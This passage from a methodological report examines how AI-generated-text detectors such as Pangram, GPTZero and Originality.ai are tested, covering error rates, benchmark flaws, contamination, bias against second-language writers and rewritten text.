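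Despite those figures, the dates that appeared in the explanations had almost no effect on the verdicts of Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, no more than four of each model's 190 verdicts on either prose or ideas changed, which is no more than changed when they ran the same prompt twice. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend on the dates. With the new years, 29 of its verdicts on ideas switched to AI and one switched to human.

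## Tests on public collections of text

Most published tests of detectors start from human writing that is already public, such as news archives, product reviews, old novels or forum posts, nearly always from before ChatGPT. The tester has language models write new texts on the same subjects, runs both sets through the detectors and counts the errors. These tests cost little to run, and anyone with the same data can repeat them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the web pages that AI search engines cite, checked its detectors with a small version that used 200 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of them, but by the 3/n rule, this only shows that each detector's false positive rate is likely below about 1.5%.

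### Four detectors on six genres

Jabarian and Imas ran a much larger test of this kind in 2025. They took 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020, from six public datasets: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and at about the same length, for a total of 7,968 AI texts. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open classifier called RoBERTa, which OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, its 2019 model.

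The table shows the commercial detectors' error rates at the thresholds that maximize Youden's J. Each detector's FNR is for the generator, out of the four, whose text it missed most often.

| Genre | Average words (human) | Pangram FPR | Pangram FNR | GPTZero FPR | GPTZero FNR | Originality.ai FPR | Originality.ai FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
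| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

All three detectors did worse on reviews than on résumés. RoBERTa was useless, with an FPR between 31% and 78% depending on the genre.

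These thresholds overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate one for each genre using the same texts they then scored. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and an ordinary user would not know to change it that much. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI text, depending on the generator. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of AI text. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's text. It missed that much even though it ranked Opus 4's text above human text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.984 in every genre.

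About 8% of the passages had fewer than 50 words. On these, Pangram's FPR ranged from zero to 2.5% and GPTZero's from zero to 3.3%, while Originality.ai returned no score for some of them. GPTZero missed 44% of Opus 4's very short news passages and Pangram missed 22%, but these figures probably represent four and two texts out of nine, because every miss rate for short news is a multiple of one ninth.

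Jabarian and Imas also ran every AI text through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. Pangram then missed at most 5% of the texts in any genre, while Originality.ai missed 2% to 21% and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%, depending on the genre. Pangram may not do as well with other humanizers or kinds of writing, since *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports average Pangram scores close to zero for humanized scientific abstracts.

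### A cap on false accusations

Jabarian and Imas compared the detectors under the same policy caps on the false positive rate (FPR), though a cap can also limit the false negative rate (FNR). The ranges below cover the four generators.

| Detector | FNR with a cap of 0.5% | FNR with a cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
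| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Pangram was the only detector to meet the 0.5% cap and still catch nearly all the AI text. The other two commercial detectors failed to do this, for different reasons.

GPTZero's scores are almost all close to 0 or 1. It flagged the same 0.71% of human passages, about 14 of the 1,992, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A 0.5% cap on false positives allows only nine. The 14 passages scored so high that GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing, which raised its false negative rate (FNR) to 100%. With five fewer false positives, it would have met the cap with an FNR under 3%.

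The best threshold for Originality.ai's scores was 0.43 for news and 0.003 for novels. A single threshold high enough to avoid flagging human writing in one genre therefore missed AI text in another.

The paper also includes a cap of 0.01% on the false positive rate, but 1,992 passages are too few to test it. A single false flag, which is what Pangram recorded, gives a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap.

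### New collections and unseen generators

Companies don't disclose everything their detectors learned from, so outsiders can't tell how unfamiliar a test is to them. With an open classifier, researchers can train on one collection and test on another. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, did this with two collections of questions and answers:

- HC3 has 23,363 questions on finance, medicine and other subjects, each with a human answer and one from ChatGPT.
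- ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers took 15,000 questions with human answers and had Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer them too.

The study matched each human answer with an AI answer whose word count was within 20% of its own, then trained several kinds of classifier. The RoBERTa classifier is the same type of network as the detector that failed in the previous test, but it was trained on new data. The results for three of the classifiers trained on HC3 are below.

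| Classifier | AUROC on HC3 | Accuracy on HC3 | AUROC on ELI5 | Accuracy on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 96.8% | 0.974 | 79.7% |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 95.0% | 0.958 | 88.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 88.9% | 0.876 | 57.3% |

The detectors' scores were much more reliable for ranking AI text above human text than for classifying texts with a fixed threshold. DeBERTa-v3 gave human-written answers in ELI5 an average score of 0.85, so at the usual threshold of 0.5 it labeled most of them as AI.

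Switching to new generators hurt detection less than switching to a new collection. RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993 on answers to HC3 questions from five open models it had not seen in training. On the same models' answers to ELI5 questions, DeBERTa-v3's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61, little better than guessing. The change of domain that Baidya and colleagues blame for this can't be the whole explanation, because 69% of the HC3 questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. Differences in how the two collections were put together may matter as much as subject or tone.

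### Prompted models in the same benchmark

Baidya and colleagues also asked seven general-purpose models to judge the texts: TinyLlama-1.1B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 7B and 14B), Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-13B and GPT-4o-mini. The first six are small open models, and GPT-4o-mini was OpenAI's budget model in 2024. All seven are far weaker than the models Desai and colleagues prompted in 2026.

Without examples in the prompt, the two smallest models were close to guessing. Llama-2-13B reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both collections, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.847 on HC3 and 0.909 on ELI5. RoBERTa scored above 0.999 when tested on the collection it was trained on. Even plain perplexity, computed with the smallest version of GPT-2, reached 0.91 on both.

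The comparison favours the trained classifiers, which were trained on thousands of answers from the same collection. A fairer comparison uses classifiers trained only on HC3 and then tested on ELI5. GPT-4o-mini's 0.909 is still below RoBERTa's 0.974, but it is above DeBERTa-v3's 0.876 and the 0.863 and 0.830 of two other trained classifiers. GPT-4o-mini was tested on only 200 texts per collection, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

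The prompt strongly affected the scores. Llama-2-13B tended to answer "no" whatever the text, and it first scored between 0.36 and 0.71. Its scores rose after the researchers reversed the question and corrected for the model's habitual answer. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made most of the models perform worse, and lowered GPT-4o-mini's AUROC on HC3 from 0.847 to 0.716. Asking for reasoning before the answer raised Llama-2-13B's scores to between 0.88 and 0.90, but that test used only 30 texts per collection. The same change lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores. A prompted model can therefore score poorly because of its prompt, and these results are weak evidence of what a frontier model can do.

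### Hidden tests and graded difficulty

Researchers who build both a detector and its test can adjust one to suit the other, even without meaning to. A shared task prevents this because the organisers keep the test texts secret and the competing teams submit finished software. PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, has run a shared task on detecting AI text since 2024, called "Voight-Kampff".

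*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how 24 detectors performed in the task's 2025 round. The test combined fiction, essays and news with text from 14 models, some of it disguised, and the organisers kept nearly all text from OpenAI's o1 models out of the training data. The winner, a classifier built on the open model Qwen3-14B, had an FPR of 0.6% and an FNR of 1.8%. The runner-up missed 10.7% of the AI text. Binoculars, which the organisers ran for comparison, flagged 26% of the human text. They had set its threshold for accuracy rather than a low FPR, so this doesn't contradict the much lower rate that Hans and colleagues reported.

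Keeping test data secret matters because a detector's results on visible data can understate its errors. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) reports that a simple word-frequency classifier flagged 66 of 1,277 human texts (5.2%) in the validation data that participants could see. On the hidden test, its average false positive rate was 10.6%.

One part of the hidden test contained 22 human texts, and the detectors wrongly flagged 15% of them on average. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this to two texts, the 1992 Maastricht Treaty and a 2025 introduction to language models. Even if every detector flagged both, the rate would be only 9%, so detectors must have flagged other texts too. Still, the treaty's formulaic clauses are a plausible cause of false flags.

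*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) presents a benchmark that measures how much rewording it takes to defeat a detector. It has 87,500 human documents from before 2021 and 612,500 rephrasings of them by seven small open models. A program then replaces a larger share of the words in the AI versions at each step, either at random or by swapping words typical of AI for words typical of people.

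The benchmark also replaces AUROC, which gives as much weight to an FPR of 60% as to one of 1%. It instead uses an average detection rate in which the weight halves with every five-point rise in the FPR. On text that Llama-3.1-8B had rephrased, Binoculars had a slightly higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT (0.954 against 0.946) but a lower weighted score (0.740 against 0.803). Ayoobi and colleagues multiply the weighted score by a measure of how steady the FPR is across genres and generators. Random word swaps cut the combined score by 41% for Binoculars and 62% for Fast-DetectGPT. The steadiness measure is flawed because it uses a new best threshold for every case, while a school would use one threshold throughout.

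### What can distort the results

A test on public text is sound only if authorship is the one difference a detector can use to tell the human texts from the AI texts. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024) checked the datasets from competitions and research papers, and every dataset failed at least one of the paper's quality tests.

The best-known problem is a difference in length between the human and AI texts. If the AI answers in a collection are longer, counting words can inflate a classifier's accuracy. In *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, some models wrote more than people and others wrote less. Matching lengths before training removes this difference. Testers can also check its effect afterwards. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of fiction in which the median human story had 4,973 words and the median AI story 3,355, tested its classifier on the full test set and on a subset with matched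 lengths. The classifier scored 93.2% on both, so it wasn't relying on length.

Short texts are also harder to judge. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, the shortest genres were both reviews, so it's unclear whether length or genre caused the extra errors. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) tested length alone by cutting the same essays from about 300 words down to 50, and every detector got worse. The threshold may also need to change with length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) calculates that, under a simple statistical model, a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts would flag 12.2% of human texts a quarter as long. With real scores, the rate fell instead, and a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts flagged only 1% of those ten tokens long. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the rate back to 5%.

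Formatting usually inflates accuracy as well. Human text copied from web pages or PDFs often contains debris that fresh AI text lacks. *M4GT-Bench* (2024) found extra blank lines and stray bullet points in its human text, and *HACo-Det* (2025) found HTML tags and readers' comments. Some of the old novels that Jabarian and Imas used have no full stops, and novels make up half of their human passages. A classifier that learns such clues will do worse on clean text. Testers can avoid this by cleaning human and AI texts in the same way and comparing them as plain text.

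Topic has the same effect when the human and AI texts are about different things, and pairing them by subject fixes it. Pairing doesn't help if the collection leaves out difficult subjects. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports false positives on technical writing, where a restricted vocabulary can look like AI. A test of novels and reviews will therefore understate the false positive rate for lab reports or contracts. The test needs to include such writing and give the error rates for it separately. Keeping some subjects out of the training data also helps, because it exposes clues that don't carry over to new subjects. In a related PAN task, *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) found that clues tied to particular generators were strong in training and never appeared in new domains.

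General-purpose models consider a text's content, so dates and other facts can reveal to them whether a human or an AI wrote it. One human news article in Jabarian and Imas's collection mentions "Tuesday, Feb. 14" and quotes real state senators. GPT-4.1's version has no date or names, and Claude Sonnet 4's includes two invented senators. A model that recognises the real event can label all three correctly without considering the style. This lowers both error rates, but on rewritten articles the same clue causes detectors to miss AI text. Testers can change the dates, as Desai and colleagues did, or use human and AI texts from the same months.

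Dirty labels can push the results in either direction:

- AI text in the human set raises the apparent FPR, because a correct flag counts as an error. Using only text from before ChatGPT largely prevents this. As a further check, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 old web pages, of which an open detector had flagged 1,593. Pangram flagged two pages, neither of them among the 1,593, so the open detector's flags were almost certainly mistakes.
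- Human text in the AI set raises the apparent FNR. When the PAN organisers asked for a continuation of a novel, OpenAI's o1-mini first reproduced two paragraphs of Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor*. Searching the AI texts for copied passages would catch this.
- Refusals lower the FNR, because they are easy to recognise. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a counterpart to one offensive blog post, and Jabarian and Imas print its refusal among their examples of AI text. Testers should remove these before scoring.

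The hardest problem to rule out is that the detector has already trained on the human text in the test. All six datasets in the test by Jabarian and Imas are public, and Pangram Labs trains on similar writing. If the company used any of the test passages in its hard negative mining, it may already have corrected the errors the test was meant to find. The measured FPR would then be lower than the FPR on new writing, and matching texts by length or topic would not fix this. General-purpose models have the same advantage, since many have probably trained on the novels in Project Gutenberg. Isley and colleagues found low FPRs for Pangram and GPTZero on old admissions essays that applicants had submitted privately, which is somewhat reassuring. The surest way to avoid overlap with training data is to test on human writing that has never been public.

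## Tests on private and newly written human text

To measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, a tester needs text that was certainly written by a person and that the detector was not trained on. Public text rarely meets both conditions. A news article from 2015 was almost certainly written by a person, but the detector may have been trained on it. Using an article from last month avoids that problem, but its author may have used a chatbot.

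Training a detector on the old articles makes its measured false positive rate too low, while undisclosed AI text among the new articles makes the rate too high. If the old and new texts are otherwise similar, the true rate should lie between the two measured rates.

Some results from imperfect tests are therefore still reliable. If a detector flags an article from 2015 as AI-written, that is an error, even if the detector was trained on the article. If a detector that catches AI text in other tests flags nothing in a set of new articles, its false positive rate is probably low, because any AI text hidden among them could only have added flags.

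Even web text dated before 2022 needs checking for AI writing, because a page can keep its original date after someone adds to it. Desai and colleagues excluded some of this older text from their false positive counts because it ended with AI-written summaries. They also excluded machine-translated spam.

### How much new writing is AI-generated

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of all web pages, old and new, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web, the first from January 2019. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

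AI-written text is more common among new web pages than among web pages overall, which matters to testers who collect new writing. For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran an open detector from Pangram Labs on 490,000 English-language pages. It found signs of AI authorship in 35% of the pages from July 2026 that carried a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pew notes that a study based on the Internet Archive found the same figure for newly published websites.

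These estimates rely on detectors, but the detectors' own mistakes are unlikely to be the main explanation for them. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports results from a detector from another developer, Desklib, on two large collections of web text. The estimated probability of AI text was flat until ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. A detector that simply mistook ordinary web prose for AI text would have flagged the older pages too.

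The exact percentages are less certain. There was hardly any AI text to find in 2019, yet Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimates for that year range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how central a site is in the web's network of links. Their correction probably leaves in some human text wrongly flagged as AI, so the figure for 2026 could also be a few points too high.

### The effect of a few hidden AI texts

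Even a small amount of undisclosed AI text in a supposedly human test set can ruin a measurement of a low false positive rate. The measured rate is the share of the whole set that the detector flags. As before, this is πD + (1 − π)F, but π is now the share of undisclosed AI texts.

The table gives the result for a detector that catches 97% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.01% of human text.

| AI texts in the "human" set | Measured FPR |
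|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.98% |
| 35 in 100 | 34% |

If one contributor in a thousand submitted AI-written text as their own, this detector's measured false positive rate would be about eleven times its true rate. Web pages dated 2026 would be useless for measuring that rate, because most of the pages the detector flagged would actually be AI-written.

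Using a second detector to remove the AI texts also removes the human texts that it wrongly flags, and the first detector may well make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ruled out Pangram 4 as an independent check on Pangram Labs' open model because the two make such similar errors. Desai and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested general-purpose models on recent news, because they relied only on Pangram to identify which articles were human.

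### Four sources of human text

A tester can avoid most of these problems by choosing the source of the text carefully. The main options are below.

| Source | Certainty that a person wrote it | Chance that the detector has seen it | How typical the writers are | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished archive from before 2022 | Very high | Very low | Typical of the institution's own writers | Permission and preparation | The writers did not expect anyone to share it |
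| Writing volunteered by known authors | High with dated files, otherwise a matter of trust | Low if unpublished | Often unusual | Low | The authors can consent |
| Writing commissioned under supervision | High | None at first use | Depends on recruitment and the task | High | The authors can consent beforehand |
| Text published after the system's release | Low | None for that version | Typical of published writing only | Very low | Already public |

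**Unpublished archives** best combine known authorship with a low chance that the text appeared in training data. The clearest example is the old admissions essays on which Isley and colleagues found low false positive rates. Few institutions can share such essays, so other researchers usually can't repeat the test on the same texts.

An archive also shows how people wrote before chatbots were common, and they may write differently now. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted* (2026) reports that some authors have changed their style to avoid sounding like AI, which would make false flags rarer than in the archive. Other people may have picked up habits from the chatbots they use every day, which would make false flags more common. Visokay and colleagues allow for such changes in their model by letting a detector's error rates shift after 2022.

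**Volunteered writing** is easy to collect, but the volunteers are rarely a fair sample. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports a test of Pangram on about 80,000 words of the blogger's own unpublished writing. Most of it came from two science fiction novels written years before ChatGPT, and about 10,000 words came from recent blog posts. Pangram flagged none of it. The novels are strong evidence because their age indicates that a human wrote them, and Pangram is unlikely to have trained on unpublished text. Readers have to take Whitcomb's word that the blog posts are human, but undisclosed AI use would not have made Pangram's false positive rate look better, since it flagged nothing. Whitcomb acknowledges that the result covers only one person's style.

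Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, got the opposite result with a new passage about something that does not exist. Brinsa used Grammarly for typos and punctuation but no other automated tool, and Pangram scored the passage as 100% AI. After Claude rewrote it to evade detection, the score fell to 74%. The 100% score could be a false positive, but Grammarly can also rewrite sentences, so an outsider would need a record of its changes to be sure.

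People who volunteer their writing because a detector flagged it are a biased sample, and the dates they give need checking. Whitcomb describes an academic who said that Pangram had labelled papers from 2016 and earlier as fully AI. Another user traced the flagged text to an abstract of about 200 words and got the same result, but Whitcomb doubts that the abstract is as old as its author said. A file with a verifiable date would have settled the abstract's age.

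**Commissioned writing** lets the tester choose the topic, the length and the mix of writers. The tester can be fairly sure that the writers did not use AI if they work in a room without internet access or on a computer that records every keystroke. A recording alone is weaker evidence, because someone can type out a chatbot's answer from a phone. People write differently under time pressure, so a supervised essay may not resemble one that a student revises at home for a week.

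One collection in the tests by Desai and colleagues contains stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Pangram 4.1 identified the prose as human in 96% of a sample of these stories, compared with 100% for texts with human ideas and human prose. All the published scores for this group are multiples of 2%, so the sample probably contained 50 stories, of which Pangram got two wrong. Pangram may have been mistaken, or the writers may have kept some of the model's wording. A record of how they wrote the stories could show which.

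The cost of commissioning essays limits how low a false-positive rate a test can establish. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 300 essays with no false flags to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. At $20 per essay, the first test would cost $6,000 and the second $600,000. Running the detectors is much cheaper. At the list prices that Desai and colleagues give, 1,000 documents of about 750 words cost $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, so 30,000 would cost about $11,300 with Pangram and $800 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

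**Text published after a system's release** cannot have been in its training data, and it costs almost nothing to collect. But it is the weakest option for measuring false positives, because some of it is undisclosed AI text. Detector companies also update their products often, so an article that was new to one version may be in the training data of the next.

### What happens to private text after a test

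Testing a commercial detector on private writing requires sending that writing to the company. To protect the writers' privacy, the tester first needs to know how long the company keeps submitted text, who can read it, and whether the company may train on it. Training also affects later tests. If the company trains its next detector on the text, the tester can't use that text to check whether the product has improved, because it is already in the detector's training data.

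Publishing the texts a detector misclassified has a similar effect. Other researchers can check the errors, but the company can also fix those cases without improving the detector on other writing. A tester could publish some of the texts and hold back the rest to test later versions of the detector.

Removing the writers' names gives less protection than it used to. Desai and colleagues had access to about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer from the text alone in 55% of cases. The university's ethics board had reviewed the study.

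The risk of being identified from writing style is much higher for people who have published a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. A typical student is much harder to identify from style than a well-known academic, though an admissions essay may contain personal details that identify its author. Running an open detector on the institution's own computers keeps the essays there, but the small open models are much less accurate.

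### The Authors Guild test

In 2026 the Authors Guild, an American organisation for professional writers, tested five detectors on ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier. The articles included reports on court cases, an obituary of Joan Didion and a notice congratulating Louise Erdrich on a Pulitzer Prize. The Guild pasted each article into each detector and recorded the resulting AI percentage.

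| Detector | Lowest score | Highest score | Average | Articles above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% | 0.2% | 0 of 10 |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% | 1.6% | 0 of 10 |
| ZeroGPT | 5.3% | 76.3% | 39% | 4 of 10 |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% | 87.2% | 10 of 10 |

The failures are the most informative results. ZeroGPT rated the Didion obituary 66% AI and the Erdrich notice 76.3%, and Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71%. Training on the articles would not explain these high scores. ZeroGPT flagged four articles at a 50% threshold and would have flagged seven at 20%.

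The good scores are weaker evidence. The articles were public, so the successful detectors may have trained on them. The articles also came from one organisation and were similar in style. Even if they were independent, a detector with a false positive rate of 26% would make no errors on ten human texts about one time in twenty.

The Guild did not test any AI text, so its results don't show how much AI writing the detectors miss. A program that labeled every text "human" would have matched Pangram's perfect score. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* also notes that plenty of AI text could still get past the detectors that did well. The Guild could easily have tested this by asking several chatbots for articles on the same ten subjects and running them through the same detectors.

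The Guild also argues that detectors cannot tell a highly skilled writer from a model that has learned to imitate one, because the models were trained on polished prose. Its own results don't support so broad a claim, since the articles are polished, professional prose and three of the five detectors gave none of them more than 9%. The argument may hold for some literary styles, but testing it would require fiction and essays by many authors and AI imitations of their work.

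### Writers who use English as a second language

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for one group. If 500 of 10,000 human essays are by students still learning English, and a detector wrongly flags 2% of those essays and none of the others, the published overall rate would be 0.1%, one-twentieth of the rate for those students.

The best-known evidence of such a bias is a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of this writing. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites the figure as evidence that detectors are failing now, but does not mention that it is three years old. Goldbach's company sells a competitor to detectors, software that documents the writing process.

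The result was serious for the detectors of the time. A plausible explanation is that people writing in a second language often choose common words and simple constructions, which a detector that relies on perplexity tends to mistake for AI writing. According to Brinsa, GPTZero stopped using perplexity in autumn 2023 and moved to a trained network. The 61% figure therefore can't be applied to the current version of GPTZero, or to other trained classifiers, without a new test.

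Pangram Labs has published a test of Pangram 4 on 25,996 student essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection. It reported no false positives, including on essays by students learning English. If the essays were independent and new to the detector, the upper bound on the overall false-positive rate would be about 0.01%. The bound for any subgroup is higher because it contains fewer essays. If a tenth of the essays were by English learners, the bound for them would be about 0.12%.

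In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily (2026) finds the perfect score suspicious because perfect results often mean that test data has leaked into the training data. She also criticises the company for reporting only false positives in some case studies and only false negatives in others, because a detector can easily avoid one kind of error by making more of the other.

The score is plausible in itself. At the company's claimed false positive rate of 0.0041%, Pangram should make about one error on this many essays, and it would make none about a third of the time. But the essays are public and the company ran the test, so Emily's concern about contamination still applies. The result is much stronger evidence against a bias as large as the one reported in 2023 than against a small one, because some leakage would be unlikely to hide an error rate near 61% in one group while the detector performed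 well in tests on other unseen writing.

Recent writing can't easily show whether detectors are biased against second-language writers, because these writers also have more reason to use AI. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* describes how journals expect a high standard of English, which often forces non-native speakers to pay for proofreading. A chatbot does similar work for very little money. If a detector flags more new papers by these researchers, it may be biased against their English, or it may be correctly detecting AI editing. Telling the two apart requires their unpublished writing from before 2022, or new writing produced under supervision.

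### The Pan-African Review articles

A related dispute in October 2026 concerned African writers. The Pan-African Review's *AI learned from human writers now human writers are on trial* argues that people are being accused of using AI because they write fluent, careful English, which the models learned from human writers. According to Whitcomb, the article says detectors are biased against African writers for this reason, and Pangram labels the article 100% AI.

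If Pangram mistakes this style for AI, it should also flag the magazine's older articles. Whitcomb reports that the blogger Cremieux ran 150 articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none. The share flagged rose slightly in 2024 and steeply in 2025 and 2026.

This result rules out a large bias if the articles were new to Pangram. If the false positive rate were 5%, the chance of no flags in 150 independent articles would be less than one in 2,000. The result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 2%. The sample runs to the end of 2023, so it may include a few articles from the first year after ChatGPT's release, but any AI text among them would have made flags more likely.

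One objection is that Pangram Labs may have trained on the older articles, labelled as human, but could not have trained on the newer ones, so its detector could still be biased against new writing in the same style. Cremieux raised this with Max Spero, the company's chief executive, who said Pangram had not trained on the magazine's articles.

Outsiders can't verify that answer. The company has used large collections of web pages in its research, and these collections can include a magazine's articles even if nobody chose them. Contamination is therefore possible, but it isn't needed to explain the results, because Pangram's low error rate on the private admissions essays shows that it can recognise human writing it has not trained on.

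The magazine's editors could provide a much stronger test if they still have rejected submissions or unedited drafts from before 2022. Those texts would come from similar writers, and Pangram Labs is very unlikely to have trained on them. The test would show how often Pangram wrongly flags this kind of writing, but not who wrote any particular article from 2026.

### The claim about *Moby-Dick*

Brinsa also reports a test of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, published in 1851, from a client project. Pangram did not accept the whole novel at once, so Brinsa's team divided it into blocks, scanned each one separately and added up the results. In total, 44% of the novel was classified as AI. Brinsa notes that Pangram did not give this score to the book as a whole.

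Block size could matter a great deal, since detectors make more mistakes on short passages and can classify an extract differently from the whole text. The result also depends on the counting method, because counting every word in a flagged block as AI would give a higher figure than counting only the passages that Pangram marked within it.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the larger test by Jabarian and Imas, in which Pangram flagged none of 1,000 excerpts from novels at a threshold of 0.5. At a rate of 44%, it would have flagged about 440. Melville's style is unusual, and the two tests may have used different versions of Pangram, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

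Brinsa's client suggested that training on books had confused Pangram. That could explain a false flag from a detector based on perplexity, since the words of *Moby-Dick* are highly predictable to a language model that has memorised it. It doesn't explain one from a trained classifier like Pangram because, as Brinsa points out, training on Melville as an example of human writing should make the detector better at recognising his work.

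The novel is out of copyright, and scanning all of its roughly 210,000 words would cost about $105 at the list price for Pangram 4.1. Anyone who repeats the test should publish the block boundaries, the detector's version and the score for each block, and should also scan the text in longer and shorter blocks.

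## Tests on text that a model has rewritten

A model asked to reword a news report keeps the names, numbers and events, so the rewrite differs from the original in little except wording. A model given only the headline has to make up the rest, and may leave out dates or quote people who do not exist. A detector might score well on that kind of text by picking up on invented facts or a change of topic, but it can't do so on rewrites. Rewrites are therefore a harder test than directly generated text, and a fairer one of whether a detector can recognise a model's prose. They are also common in practice, since many people write a draft and then ask a chatbot to improve it.

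### Four versions of the same item

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built such a test from 1,800 English texts: 600 BBC news reports, 600 short stories and 600 web pages. Four small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, each produced three new texts for every original. The benchmark therefore has four conditions:

- **Human text:** the original.
- **Direct generation:** the model gets only the topic, such as a one-sentence summary of the news report, and writes its own text.
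- **Rewritten human text:** the model gets the full original. It must keep the meaning, the facts and the approximate length, and change the wording and sentence structure where possible.
- **Rewritten AI text:** the model gets its own directly generated text and a similar instruction to reword it.

Perrone and Romano ran five detectors on the resulting 23,400 texts. The table shows the share of AI-worded text that each detector caught at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% on the human originals.

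| Detector | Direct generation | Rewritten human text | Rewritten AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 15.1% | 83.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 78.3% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 12.2% | 64.6% |
| RoBERTa-Defense | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| BERT-Defense | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

How well a detector scored on directly generated text did not predict how well it scored on rewritten human text. Binoculars was the best detector of directly generated text, but it detected half as many of the rewritten human texts as Fast-DetectGPT did. RADAR, a classifier trained to withstand paraphrasing, lost about two percentage points when the reworded text was originally written by AI, but 55 points when the original was human.

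Much of this drop does not show in the AUROC. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell only from 0.990 on direct generation to 0.874 on rewritten human text, while its detection rate at the 1% limit fell by two thirds.

A likely reason for the drop is that the original dictates many of the words in a rewrite. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars check whether a language model would probably have chosen the words in a text. The facts and phrasing both tend to be predictable when a model writes freely, but a rewrite of a person's report has to include the names, figures and odd details from that report. A scoring model that has not seen the original gives these a low probability.

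The comparison between rewritten human text and rewritten AI text is less clean, because the models changed the human originals more than their own writing. The average edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 for human text and 0.35 for AI text. Perrone and Romano therefore do not attribute the whole gap to who wrote the original. Still, heavier rewriting puts more of the model's wording into a text, which should make rewritten human text easier to catch. The lighter changes to the AI text may instead have helped detectors by keeping it close to writing they could already recognise. Length does not explain the gap, because the rewritten AI texts were shorter, averaging 210 words against 227 for the rewritten human texts.

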